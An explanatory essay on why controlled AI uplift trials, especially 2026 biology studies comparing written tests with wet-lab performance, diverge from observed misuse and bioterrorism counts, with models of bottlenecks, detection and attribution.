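# Why laboratory findings about AI misuse differ from observed rates of misuse

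## What uplift studies measure and what misuse figures count

People misuse AI systems when they use them to prepare or commit harmful acts such as fraud, computer intrusion or making weapons. Two kinds of evidence bear on how common this is. Developers, government institutes and academics run controlled tests of what a model can do, or of how much it helps volunteers with a task that stands in for a crime. Police forces, security firms, AI companies and organizations that maintain incident databases count what offenders do. The two often don't move together, so a jump in test results may not be followed soon after by a jump in crime.

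Malcolm Murray (2025), who studies AI risk at the research organisation SaferAI, compared the disagreement to the physicist Enrico Fermi's puzzle about aliens. Fermi reportedly asked where everybody was, given how many habitable planets there ought to be. In a May 2025 essay, Murray asked, "Where is all the AI-enabled cybercrime?" Models already had skills that look useful to a criminal. They had scored above the average human on coding tasks for three years, and had been able to draft more convincing emails than people for four.

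Some of the missing crime has since been reported. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted growing evidence, mostly from AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. It found that the harm from scams, fraud and blackmail was well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity were limited. Part of the answer to Murray may therefore be that the crime exists and nobody has counted it. Separating that possibility from the others requires being fairly exact about what each kind of evidence measures.

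### Uplift, capability and the misuse rate

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio:

U = performance of the person with AI / performance of the person without it

An uplift ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means the person did five times as well with the AI as without it. Among the public trials on harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues list, the ratios run from 0.94 to 2.5. The lowest came from teams planning biological attacks and was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The highest came from people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4. If the person cannot do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and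 the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability.

A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% both give a ratio of U = 4, but they imply very different increases in the number of successful crimes. Studies also often measure "performance" as a grade, and a plan that earns twice as many points from expert markers is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

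A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, alone or with a user, under set conditions. Uplift trials and benchmarks are both capability evaluations, but in a benchmark the model answers a fixed set of questions without a user. A benchmark score is a poor measure of uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices access to several leading models and found that the models alone often outscored the novices using them, which means the novices were not getting the models' full performance.

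Organizations use the word "uplift" differently, which causes some confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects their usages. The research institute RAND applies the term to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it only for harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no humans.

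The misuse rate is the number of harmful acts involving AI in a given period and population. Nobody observes it directly. Published figures are observed rates, which count only the acts that somebody found and then linked to AI.

### Inside an uplift trial

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Fifteen were randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work with or without AI, so that any systematic difference in results came from the AI. The median study had 110 participants. Seven of the 16 looked in some way at worst-case misuse.

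Researchers cannot recruit terrorists or extortionists for those misuse studies, so they use students and professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Amazon, had 527 non-experts each plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Each participant played an invented attacker with a life history and a fixed budget, which was 7,500 dollars in three of the four domains.

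The comparison group usually has the internet but no AI, which has become hard to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can consult a commercial chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues handed out laptops that blocked AI models, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasional AI use. Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. If the AI helps, any AI use in the comparison group makes uplift look smaller than it is.

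Outcomes vary the most:

- Hong and colleagues recorded who completed physical laboratory tasks, such as keeping a line of human cells healthy through three successive transfers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.
- Zhang and colleagues scored answers to eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work.
- Gupta and colleagues had experts grade the written plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without telling them which planners had used AI. They called an advantage "material" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written with AI from the start and for plans revised with it. Nobody carried out any plan, so "likelihood of success" here is an expert's guess.

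A trial like this has a narrow scope. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied. The same interviewee complained that people conflate how well users can do a task with AI now and how well they could do it after a few more years of practice. Decisions to release a model often depend on that future skill, while a trial measures current skill.

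Test conditions can also make misuse easier than it is in practice. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content. An offender on a commercial service faces the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that developers use as safeguards against harmful use, but one who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run without the developer's supervision, may face few of these safeguards.

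### From an attempt to a published figure

Murray's own later work supplies most of what one needs to connect a trial to a crime statistic. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate yearly losses from cyberattacks as the product of four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. For a count of incidents, the damage term drops out and two new terms come in, because an act has to pass two filters before it enters a statistic:

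observed rate = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × share detected × share attributed to AI

Here, "actors" means offenders who use AI for the crime in question. "Attribution to AI" means judging from logs, artefacts or behaviour that AI played a part in an incident.

An invented example shows how much the filters matter. Suppose 2,000 offenders each make 50 attempts a year and succeed 2% of the time. Together they make 100,000 attempts and commit 2,000 successful crimes. If victims or investigators notice one in five of those crimes, 400 are known. If someone recognises AI's role in one in twenty of those, the published figure is 20.

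An uplift trial measures the chance of success, and usually only at one step of the crime. The researchers settle all the other factors themselves. They recruit the actors and set them the task, which fixes the number of people trying. They see every result, so the share detected is 1, and since they decided who would have the AI, the share attributed is 1 as well. (A trial that times its participants does say something about attempts per actor, because an offender who finishes sooner can start again sooner.)

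Murray and colleagues call a gain in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and a gain in the number of attacks (actors times attempts per actor) "volume uplift". Efficacy uplift may lead to volume uplift, since better odds may attract people who would not have tried before. Across their nine attack scenarios, no single factor accounts for most of the added risk. That finding is structured opinion, much of it from language models that the team prompted to play security experts, so it is weak evidence about crime. But if it is even roughly right, a study that measures only success rates misses much of what AI changes.

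### How a gain at one step carries through

If a trial shows a real gain at one step of a crime, the effect on the whole crime depends on how the steps fit together. They could do so in at least three ways.

When an attack requires several independent steps to succeed, its overall chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose an extortion gang has a 0.2 chance of getting into a company's network, 0.5 of spreading through it, 0.5 of locking the data and 0.4 of collecting a ransom. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02. If AI doubles the chance of getting in to 0.4, the overall chance also doubles, to 0.04. Better tools for breaking in can keep raising the overall chance proportionally until entry is certain, when the attack succeeds 10% of the time, five times the original rate.

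Improving one step can therefore multiply the overall chance of success by at most one divided by that step's current chance of success. Murray and colleagues, who multiply step probabilities in this way, did not ask their experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Perfecting such a step would multiply the overall chance by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

Independence between steps is a strong assumption, and the true effect could be larger or smaller than it implies. If AI doubles the chance of success at two steps, it quadruples the chance of completing the whole attack. But the extra people whom AI gets into a network may be less skilled than those who could have broken in unaided, and so do worse at every later step. In that case, doubling the number who get in would less than double the number who complete the attack.

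A capacity limit works differently. It can apply to cash-out, which means turning stolen data, access or a victim's payment into spendable money. Suppose a gang steals 1,000 bank accounts a month but has only enough helpers to cash out 300. If AI lets the gang steal 4,000, it still cashes out 300. An uplift study of account theft would correctly report U = 4, but the number of accounts cashed out would not change.

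Cash-out is a bottleneck in this example, meaning the step that limits how much gets done, whatever happens at the other steps. Gains at another step can still have some effect. If the gang had started with 200 accounts, a fourfold rise to 800 would have increased the number it emptied from 200 to 300, a 50% increase. A gang with 4,000 accounts can also pick the 300 richest, so the money lost may rise even if the number of victims stays the same.

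The remaining case concerns time. Let a step make up a share f of the work, and let AI speed it up s times. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − f and the accelerated part now takes f/s. The whole therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Take a fraud that costs ten hours of work, two of them spent on writing, so f = 0.2. AI makes the writing ten times as fast. The two hours become twelve minutes, the job takes 8.2 hours, and the fraudster gets through 1.22 times as many jobs as before. Even instant writing would give only 1.25. For a speed-up at one step to double the output, the step must take up at least half the work.

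*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind analysis that uses "bottleneck" for any step requiring at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources. Removing a step of exactly that size would let an attacker mount about 11% more attacks with the same resources. That would help the attacker, but such a step doesn't limit the whole operation the way cash-out does in the example above.

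A tenfold gain in a trial could mean ten times as much crime, a fifth more, or none. Readers can't tell which from the trial, because the answer depends on what else the particular crime requires, how scarce those things are, and how the people who commit it spend their time.

Changes in detection can also distort misuse figures. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year and investigators detect 20% of them, giving a published figure of 200. If incidents double to 2,000 the next year while the share detected halves to 10%, the published figure is still 200. Conversely, if the number of incidents stays the same but investigators recognize AI use in twice as many of the ones they find, the figure for AI-related crime doubles.

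Murray and colleagues also ran into this problem when they looked for baseline data for their cyber modelling. Attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can report only the attacks they have noticed. The team found widely different values for the same statistic in different sources.

### Four families of explanation

When tests and crime figures disagree, the candidate explanations fall into four families.

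- Other bottlenecks: AI improves a step that was not holding the crime back, and the gain runs out at a step that was.
- Diffusion lag: time passes between a capability being shown in a test and its routine use by offenders, so few of them are using it yet.
- Substitution: offenders use AI in place of a tool, service or worker that already did the job, and the total harm changes little.
- Reporting artefacts: the share of incidents detected or attributed to AI is low or shifting, so the published figure misstates the level of misuse or its trend.

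Several of these explanations can hold at once, and some are hard to tell apart. Substitution and better attribution both make AI-linked incidents rise while total crime of that kind stays flat. Separating them requires evidence of what offenders are doing, such as their forum posts or the logs of the AI services they use. With either a bottleneck or a diffusion lag, total crime changes little despite impressive test results. Under a lag, few offenders have adopted the tool, whereas a bottleneck can keep the total flat even when most of them have. The difference matters for forecasting because a lag ends as offenders catch up, while a bottleneck can last as long as the shortage that causes it.

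Tests can also show little uplift where there is a great deal of crime. If AI lets each offender make twenty times as many attempts without changing the chance that each one succeeds, a trial that measures success rates will show no uplift, while the number of victims rises twentyfold. Fraud fits this pattern, with modest test results and large losses.

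## Biology: large gains on written tests, small gains in a real laboratory

In February 2026 two teams published trials testing whether AI helped people with little background in biology. Both used the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues gave people problems to solve at a computer, and AI more than tripled the share they got right. When Hong and colleagues gave people tasks at a laboratory bench, about as many finished without AI as with it.

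Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack carried out with AI's help, so this section compares written tests with laboratory tests rather than comparing test results with observed misuse. The comparison is still relevant because making a biological weapon requires physical work, while most of the alarming results in biology come from written tests.

### Answers on a screen

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people in two groups. Ten came from outside the sciences, from subjects such as English, psychology and film. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI and working without it, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long coding or design task, either with or without AI.

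One of the eight task sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Participants scored on a question only if they picked every correct statement from a list and none of the false ones. Novices with AI averaged 0.277, and those without it averaged 0.051. On a similar test about handling human pathogens, the averages were 0.413 with AI and 0.104 without it. Across all eight sets, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

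Zhang and colleagues summarise this by calling novices with AI 4.16 times more accurate. That figure looks like an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracy rates, and they label the interval around it, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and at 17% they are 0.17/0.83, or about 0.205. The ratio of these odds is about 3.9, close to 4.16. Most people would read "times more accurate" as a ratio of accuracy rates, which is about 3.5.

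That is still a large effect. The same paper makes a more striking claim that calls for more caution. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts averaged 0.222, but they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison shows that a novice with AI and plenty of time can outscore a virologist with no AI and much less time.

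The one task set where AI didn't help was a long virology design problem, on which people without AI scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper describing the underlying method, and they suspect this left AI with little to add. Only 15 people did the task, and a mistake in the instructions complicated the grading, so this is weak evidence. If they are right, though, much of the gain on the other tasks came from finding and digesting information, which is only part of what a novice in a laboratory has to do, because they also have to make the experiment work.

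### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues ran their trial through Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. The trial's tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. A pipetting exercise preceded them, and an RNA measurement task followed.

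Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had an equipped laboratory, safety training and a stock list that included irrelevant materials. They all took a four-hour course in using AI before the researchers split them into groups.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* breaks the results down by task:

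| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

Cell culture shows the clearest benefit. The unrounded rates are 68.8% and 55.3%, and the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059 on a one-sided test, the more lenient kind). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. However, Hong and colleagues examined several outcomes without adjusting for their number, so one positive result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had examined only that outcome.

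The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the last step of cloning. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, without helping noticeably more of them finish the tasks within eight weeks.

### What the interval rules out

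Only nine of the 153 participants finished, so one or two lucky ones could have reversed the main result. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model, after seeing the data, that pooled results from all five tasks. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

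The range is wide when applied to a concrete task. At cloning, 18% of novices succeeded without AI. From that baseline, the lower bound implies a success rate of 13% with AI, the central estimate 26%, and the upper bound 47%. An increase to 47%, or even to 26%, would matter a great deal to someone who needed the task to work, so the trial is compatible with AI providing useful help.

The laboratory result is hard to reconcile with AI help as large as the written tests showed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 5.4 times as high as novices without it. The same ratio in the laboratory would have raised an 18% success rate to about 98%. The laboratory study found no increase near that size, and its sample of 153 was large enough to detect one.

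The trial was much less able to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence against a doubling.

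### Why the help fell short

One common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in words. A model can describe what healthy cells look like, but the novice still has to recognise them under a microscope. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work.

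The results by task fit poorly with the idea that missing hand skills were the main thing that stopped AI from helping. Experts had expected novices to struggle with cell culture because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI added more percentage points there than on any other task. Cloning involves a good deal of planning that people can do entirely at a computer, but it was the only task where the AI group did worse.

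The novices may have used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although the models could have commented on photographs of their cells or equipment. The novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues also did worse than the models could alone. But Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use nor more uploads predicted success at cell culture, which is evidence against the idea that people failed because they didn't ask enough. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people who were stuck may have asked the most, which would hide a benefit, and because the amount of use is a poor measure of its quality.

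Hong and colleagues also report that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. During the trial, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

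Novices often can't spot a wrong sequence that an expert might catch, and they may not suspect that anything is wrong. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI who said they were 100% confident in an answer were right only about 45% of the time.

### What the transcripts showed

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and one co-author), which quantifies the wrong-advice explanation. They read the participants' conversations with the models and reconstructed what the participants had done.

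They focused on one decision in the cloning task. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose which of 17 DNA fragments would fit together, and by what method. The answer follows from the sequences, so the choice takes no manual skill, and a model with enough context should be able to get it right.

The original trial data appeared to show that nearly everyone who requested materials had chosen the right ones. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the trial team recorded 56 of them as having made the right request. Only 12 of those 56 produced the correct DNA. By those figures, 44 people had a good plan but failed to carry it out in the laboratory, which would strongly support the tacit-knowledge explanation.

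But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, and the right ones were only some of them. Rodriguez and colleagues went to the laboratory notebooks to see which fragments each person had actually used in their final attempt. The picture changed a lot:

- 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination of fragments.
- Another 4 had the right fragments but the wrong method.
- That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

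Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however well they carried it out. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) that the original coding implied.

Mistaken advice may well have concealed a moderate benefit from AI on this task, perhaps close to a doubling, but it could hardly have concealed a fivefold one. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task. In the internet group, 18% did, so the ratio would have been about 1.8. This rough upper estimate is probably generous to AI, because the people who chose correctly were likely more capable than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues caution that those with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway.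 Some of the bad plans also may not have come from a model.

Hand skills still mattered. Even on the recount, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not get the right product.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The newer models also handle badly written prompts much better. Novices tend to write such prompts because they don't know the vocabulary or which details are relevant. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

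That seems likely, though other tests from the autumn of 2026 suggest that models still give wrong advice, if less often than before. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on writing complete cloning plans, which is much harder than choosing from a short list. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. It produced an acceptable protocol in 27.0% of attempts and failed to solve 14 of the 50 protocol tasks in ten tries at each. The failures were mostly near misses and rarely came from missing basic knowledge. An experienced molecular biologist would catch the errors in a routine check, which novices are the least able to do.

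Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested something closer to daily laboratory judgement. They took 20 decision points from real laboratory records, withheld what the scientists had decided, and asked AI agents what to do next. The two best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had failed to use it. Novices, unlike expert users, usually can't supply such hints.

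### Is tacit knowledge a barrier?

The trial revived an older argument about whether would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience protects the public. If laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can learn from text, then a chatbot's ability to answer virology questions is less worrying than it sounds.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio, 2026) argues against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It points out that people use the term for skills that take very different amounts of time to acquire. By its estimates, a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting and sterile handling in days with supervision, or weeks without. Learning to follow a procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose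 a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the expert end of this range are a real obstacle for novices. But they argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only skills from the easy end, so treating the whole range as one barrier overstates the difficulty. They note that US institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, that about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering organisms, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

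The cell culture result supports them, because cell culture is a classic hands-on skill and most of the trial's novices learned it in eight weeks without a teacher. The degree and competition figures are weaker evidence, since students mostly learn from instructors who correct them, and an attacker working alone has no instructor. The trial tested people working alone, and about 6% of them finished all three core tasks.

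Jia and colleagues' argument depends most on the claim that basic skills are enough. Neither the trial nor the number of biology graduates tests that claim. The trial's tasks were simplified, and nobody had to combine them into one project. But if Jia and colleagues are right about how long the skills take to learn, lacking them would deter someone with a casual interest but only delay someone determined. The trial lasted eight weeks, so it can't distinguish people who would never manage a task from people who needed twelve weeks.

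### What forecasters expected, and how quickly the result aged

Before the results came out, Hong and colleagues asked subject experts and experienced forecasters to predict them. The respondents expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. They overestimated how well novices would do in both groups, and expected AI to more than double the success rate when it made no visible difference.

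METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and whose staff helped run the trial, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. It also gave them a baseline for what novices can do without AI. Specialists had disagreed widely about this, which made it hard to judge how much a model adds.

The result started going out of date during the trial, as AI companies launched four new frontier models. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to new models as they came out, but GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The paper appeared the following February. By the time of the SecureBio and RAND analysis in November, the leading companies had replaced some of the models whose mistakes contributed to the result.

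METR thinks this mismatch is built into such trials. A company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, while this trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. METR proposes that companies keep using quick benchmarks for each release, with a laboratory trial about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the benchmarks correctly. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars, about as much as building a major biology benchmark. METR thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such work.

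The proposal relies on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model already in use is more helpful than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards on a commercial service, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before any trial shows that they need them, because good ones take months to develop.

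As of early December 2026, no team appears to have published a comparable wet-lab trial of 2026 models. The newer evidence comes from computer-based tests. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median human expert on all three of its tasks, including writing working code for a laboratory robot. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that are, in theory, most closely linked to real risk.

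Some developers are trying to make their tests more like real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, on the grounds that charts and images selected for publication may hide the ambiguity of ordinary lab results. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a simulated exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out genetic changes to three harmless organisms.

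These results make it likely that a novice in late 2026 gets better plans than the trial's participants did, but they don't show how often the novice could carry out those plans. The 1.42 estimate is probably too low for current models, especially for the parts of cloning that people do at a computer, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Are novices the wrong people to study?

Another criticism of both trials is that they studied novices instead of people with some training in biology. Someone with a few years of training knows what to ask, notices when an answer is wrong, and may need help with only one or two steps, so a better model would help them long before it helped a complete beginner. If so, a trial of novices could produce a reassuring result even while the danger from people who already know some biology was growing.

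Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise explains why AI has helped trained researchers in other studies but did little for their own volunteers. SecureBio tested a set of OpenAI's 2026 models and concluded that their potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose one adult in a thousand is a trained biologist, and that biologists are no more inclined to violence than anyone else. Then 999 of every thousand would-be attackers are novices, and a trained attacker would need to be about a thousand times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same overall risk. That could be true, because a novice's chance of success outside the trial may be close to zero. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and an equipped laboratory, and they warn against concluding that their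 participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project unaided. If a novice's chance starts close to zero, multiplying it by 1.4 changes it very little.

It is also unclear whether experts gain much more than novices in the laboratory. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory work. Those scientists already have the manual skills that the trial's novices lacked, so inexperience can't be the whole reason AI helps less there. Part of the reason may be that cells take time to grow, and faster reading and planning can't shorten an experiment that consists mostly of waiting.

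None of these studies measured how much AI helps a trained person attempt something dangerous. METR expects studies of trained people to be much harder to run than the novice trial. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight because its results could be misused. METR wants researchers to start piloting study designs now.

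## Biology: what the absence of attacks can and cannot show

No ethical experiment can test whether AI helps somebody carry out a biological attack, so the remaining evidence comes from real events. As of early December 2026, no publicly known biological attack had involved AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published early that year, said such attacks had not happened yet. In September, Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) called for layered defences before anyone shows that AI-enabled bioweapons work.

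The absence of attacks is only weak evidence that the alarming test results overstated the danger. Biological attacks were so rare before AI that a few years without one would be unsurprising even if AI had made them several times as likely.

### What the historical counts include

The University of Maryland's VNSA CBRN Event database records chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events involving violent non-state actors. In a descriptive analysis of the database, Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report 565 events from 1990 to 2020. Biological agents featured in 123 of them, which killed 19 people and injured 59. Chemical agents featured in 434, which killed 965.

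The database counts plans and threats of violence as "events", as well as violence itself, but excludes purely criminal acts with no ideological motive. It classifies each event by the agent the person meant to use, regardless of what they obtained. Ricin, a plant toxin that cannot spread from person to person, accounts for 51 of the 123 events.

Other counts use narrower definitions and are lower. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) takes its count from a 2015 risk assessment of virus research, and the review *From pandemics to preparedness* gives another.

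| Source | What it counts | Period | Number | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin and colleagues | Ideological plots, threats and attacks | 1990–2020 | 123 | 4.0 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Bioterrorism incidents | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Biological crimes | 1990–2015 | 24 | 0.9 |
| *From pandemics to preparedness* | Terrorist attacks with biological agents | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |

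Fatal attacks are much rarer than any of these. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed anyone. Five people died, and the FBI eventually blamed the letters on Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher working for the US government. The 19 deaths in the Maryland database must therefore include some that the other list omits or classifies differently. With totals this small, a few disputed cases can change the death rate severalfold.

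The Maryland data also begin too late to include the best-known American case before the letters. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* recounts that in 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. Health officials at first suspected poor hygiene among food handlers, and the cult's role came out only about a year later. Any such record may therefore omit attacks that nobody recognised.

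### Intent, attempt and success

For an attack to succeed, someone must want to carry it out, they must take practical steps towards it, and those steps must work. The trials in the previous section provide evidence about the third condition, and AI could change the first two by different amounts or not at all.

Attempts often end without an attack. Peter Bergen's 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at West Point, lists ricin plots in Britain in 2003, Cologne in 2018 and the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025. None of the plotters used the poison on anyone. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a US grand jury indicted an Ohio man in October 2026 for possessing ricin. Cases like these can raise a count of plots while a count of attacks stays at zero.

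Intent seems to be scarcer than skill. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. David Manheim, a risk researcher, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Would-be terrorists also have easier ways to kill. Bergen points out that the gunman at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 killed 49 people with no training from a terrorist group, about ten times as many as a leading bioweapons researcher killed with anthrax. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an earlier article from the same centre, the Combating Terrorism Center, says more broadly that terrorists favour cheap and reliable technology.

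Slow adoption of AI can't fully explain the absence of biological attacks. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of Islamic State had trained them in person. The group applied AI to the kinds of attack it already knew, and none of this involved weapons of mass destruction, according to Bergen's summary in CTC Sentinel. This is only one group, and the 27 interviewees may not have known everything it did, but the pattern fits a lack of interest in biological weapons better than a lack of access to chatbots.

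### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, is the usual test case because it had far more resources than an ordinary plotter. It had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and recruits from among Japan's best-educated young people. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, it sought biological weapons to cause human extinction.

In the early 1990s the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and it released material in and around Tokyo several times without any known deaths. Genetic tests years later matched the anthrax from one release to a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not cause the disease. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, and used it in an attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 that killed 13 people, or 14 by some counts.

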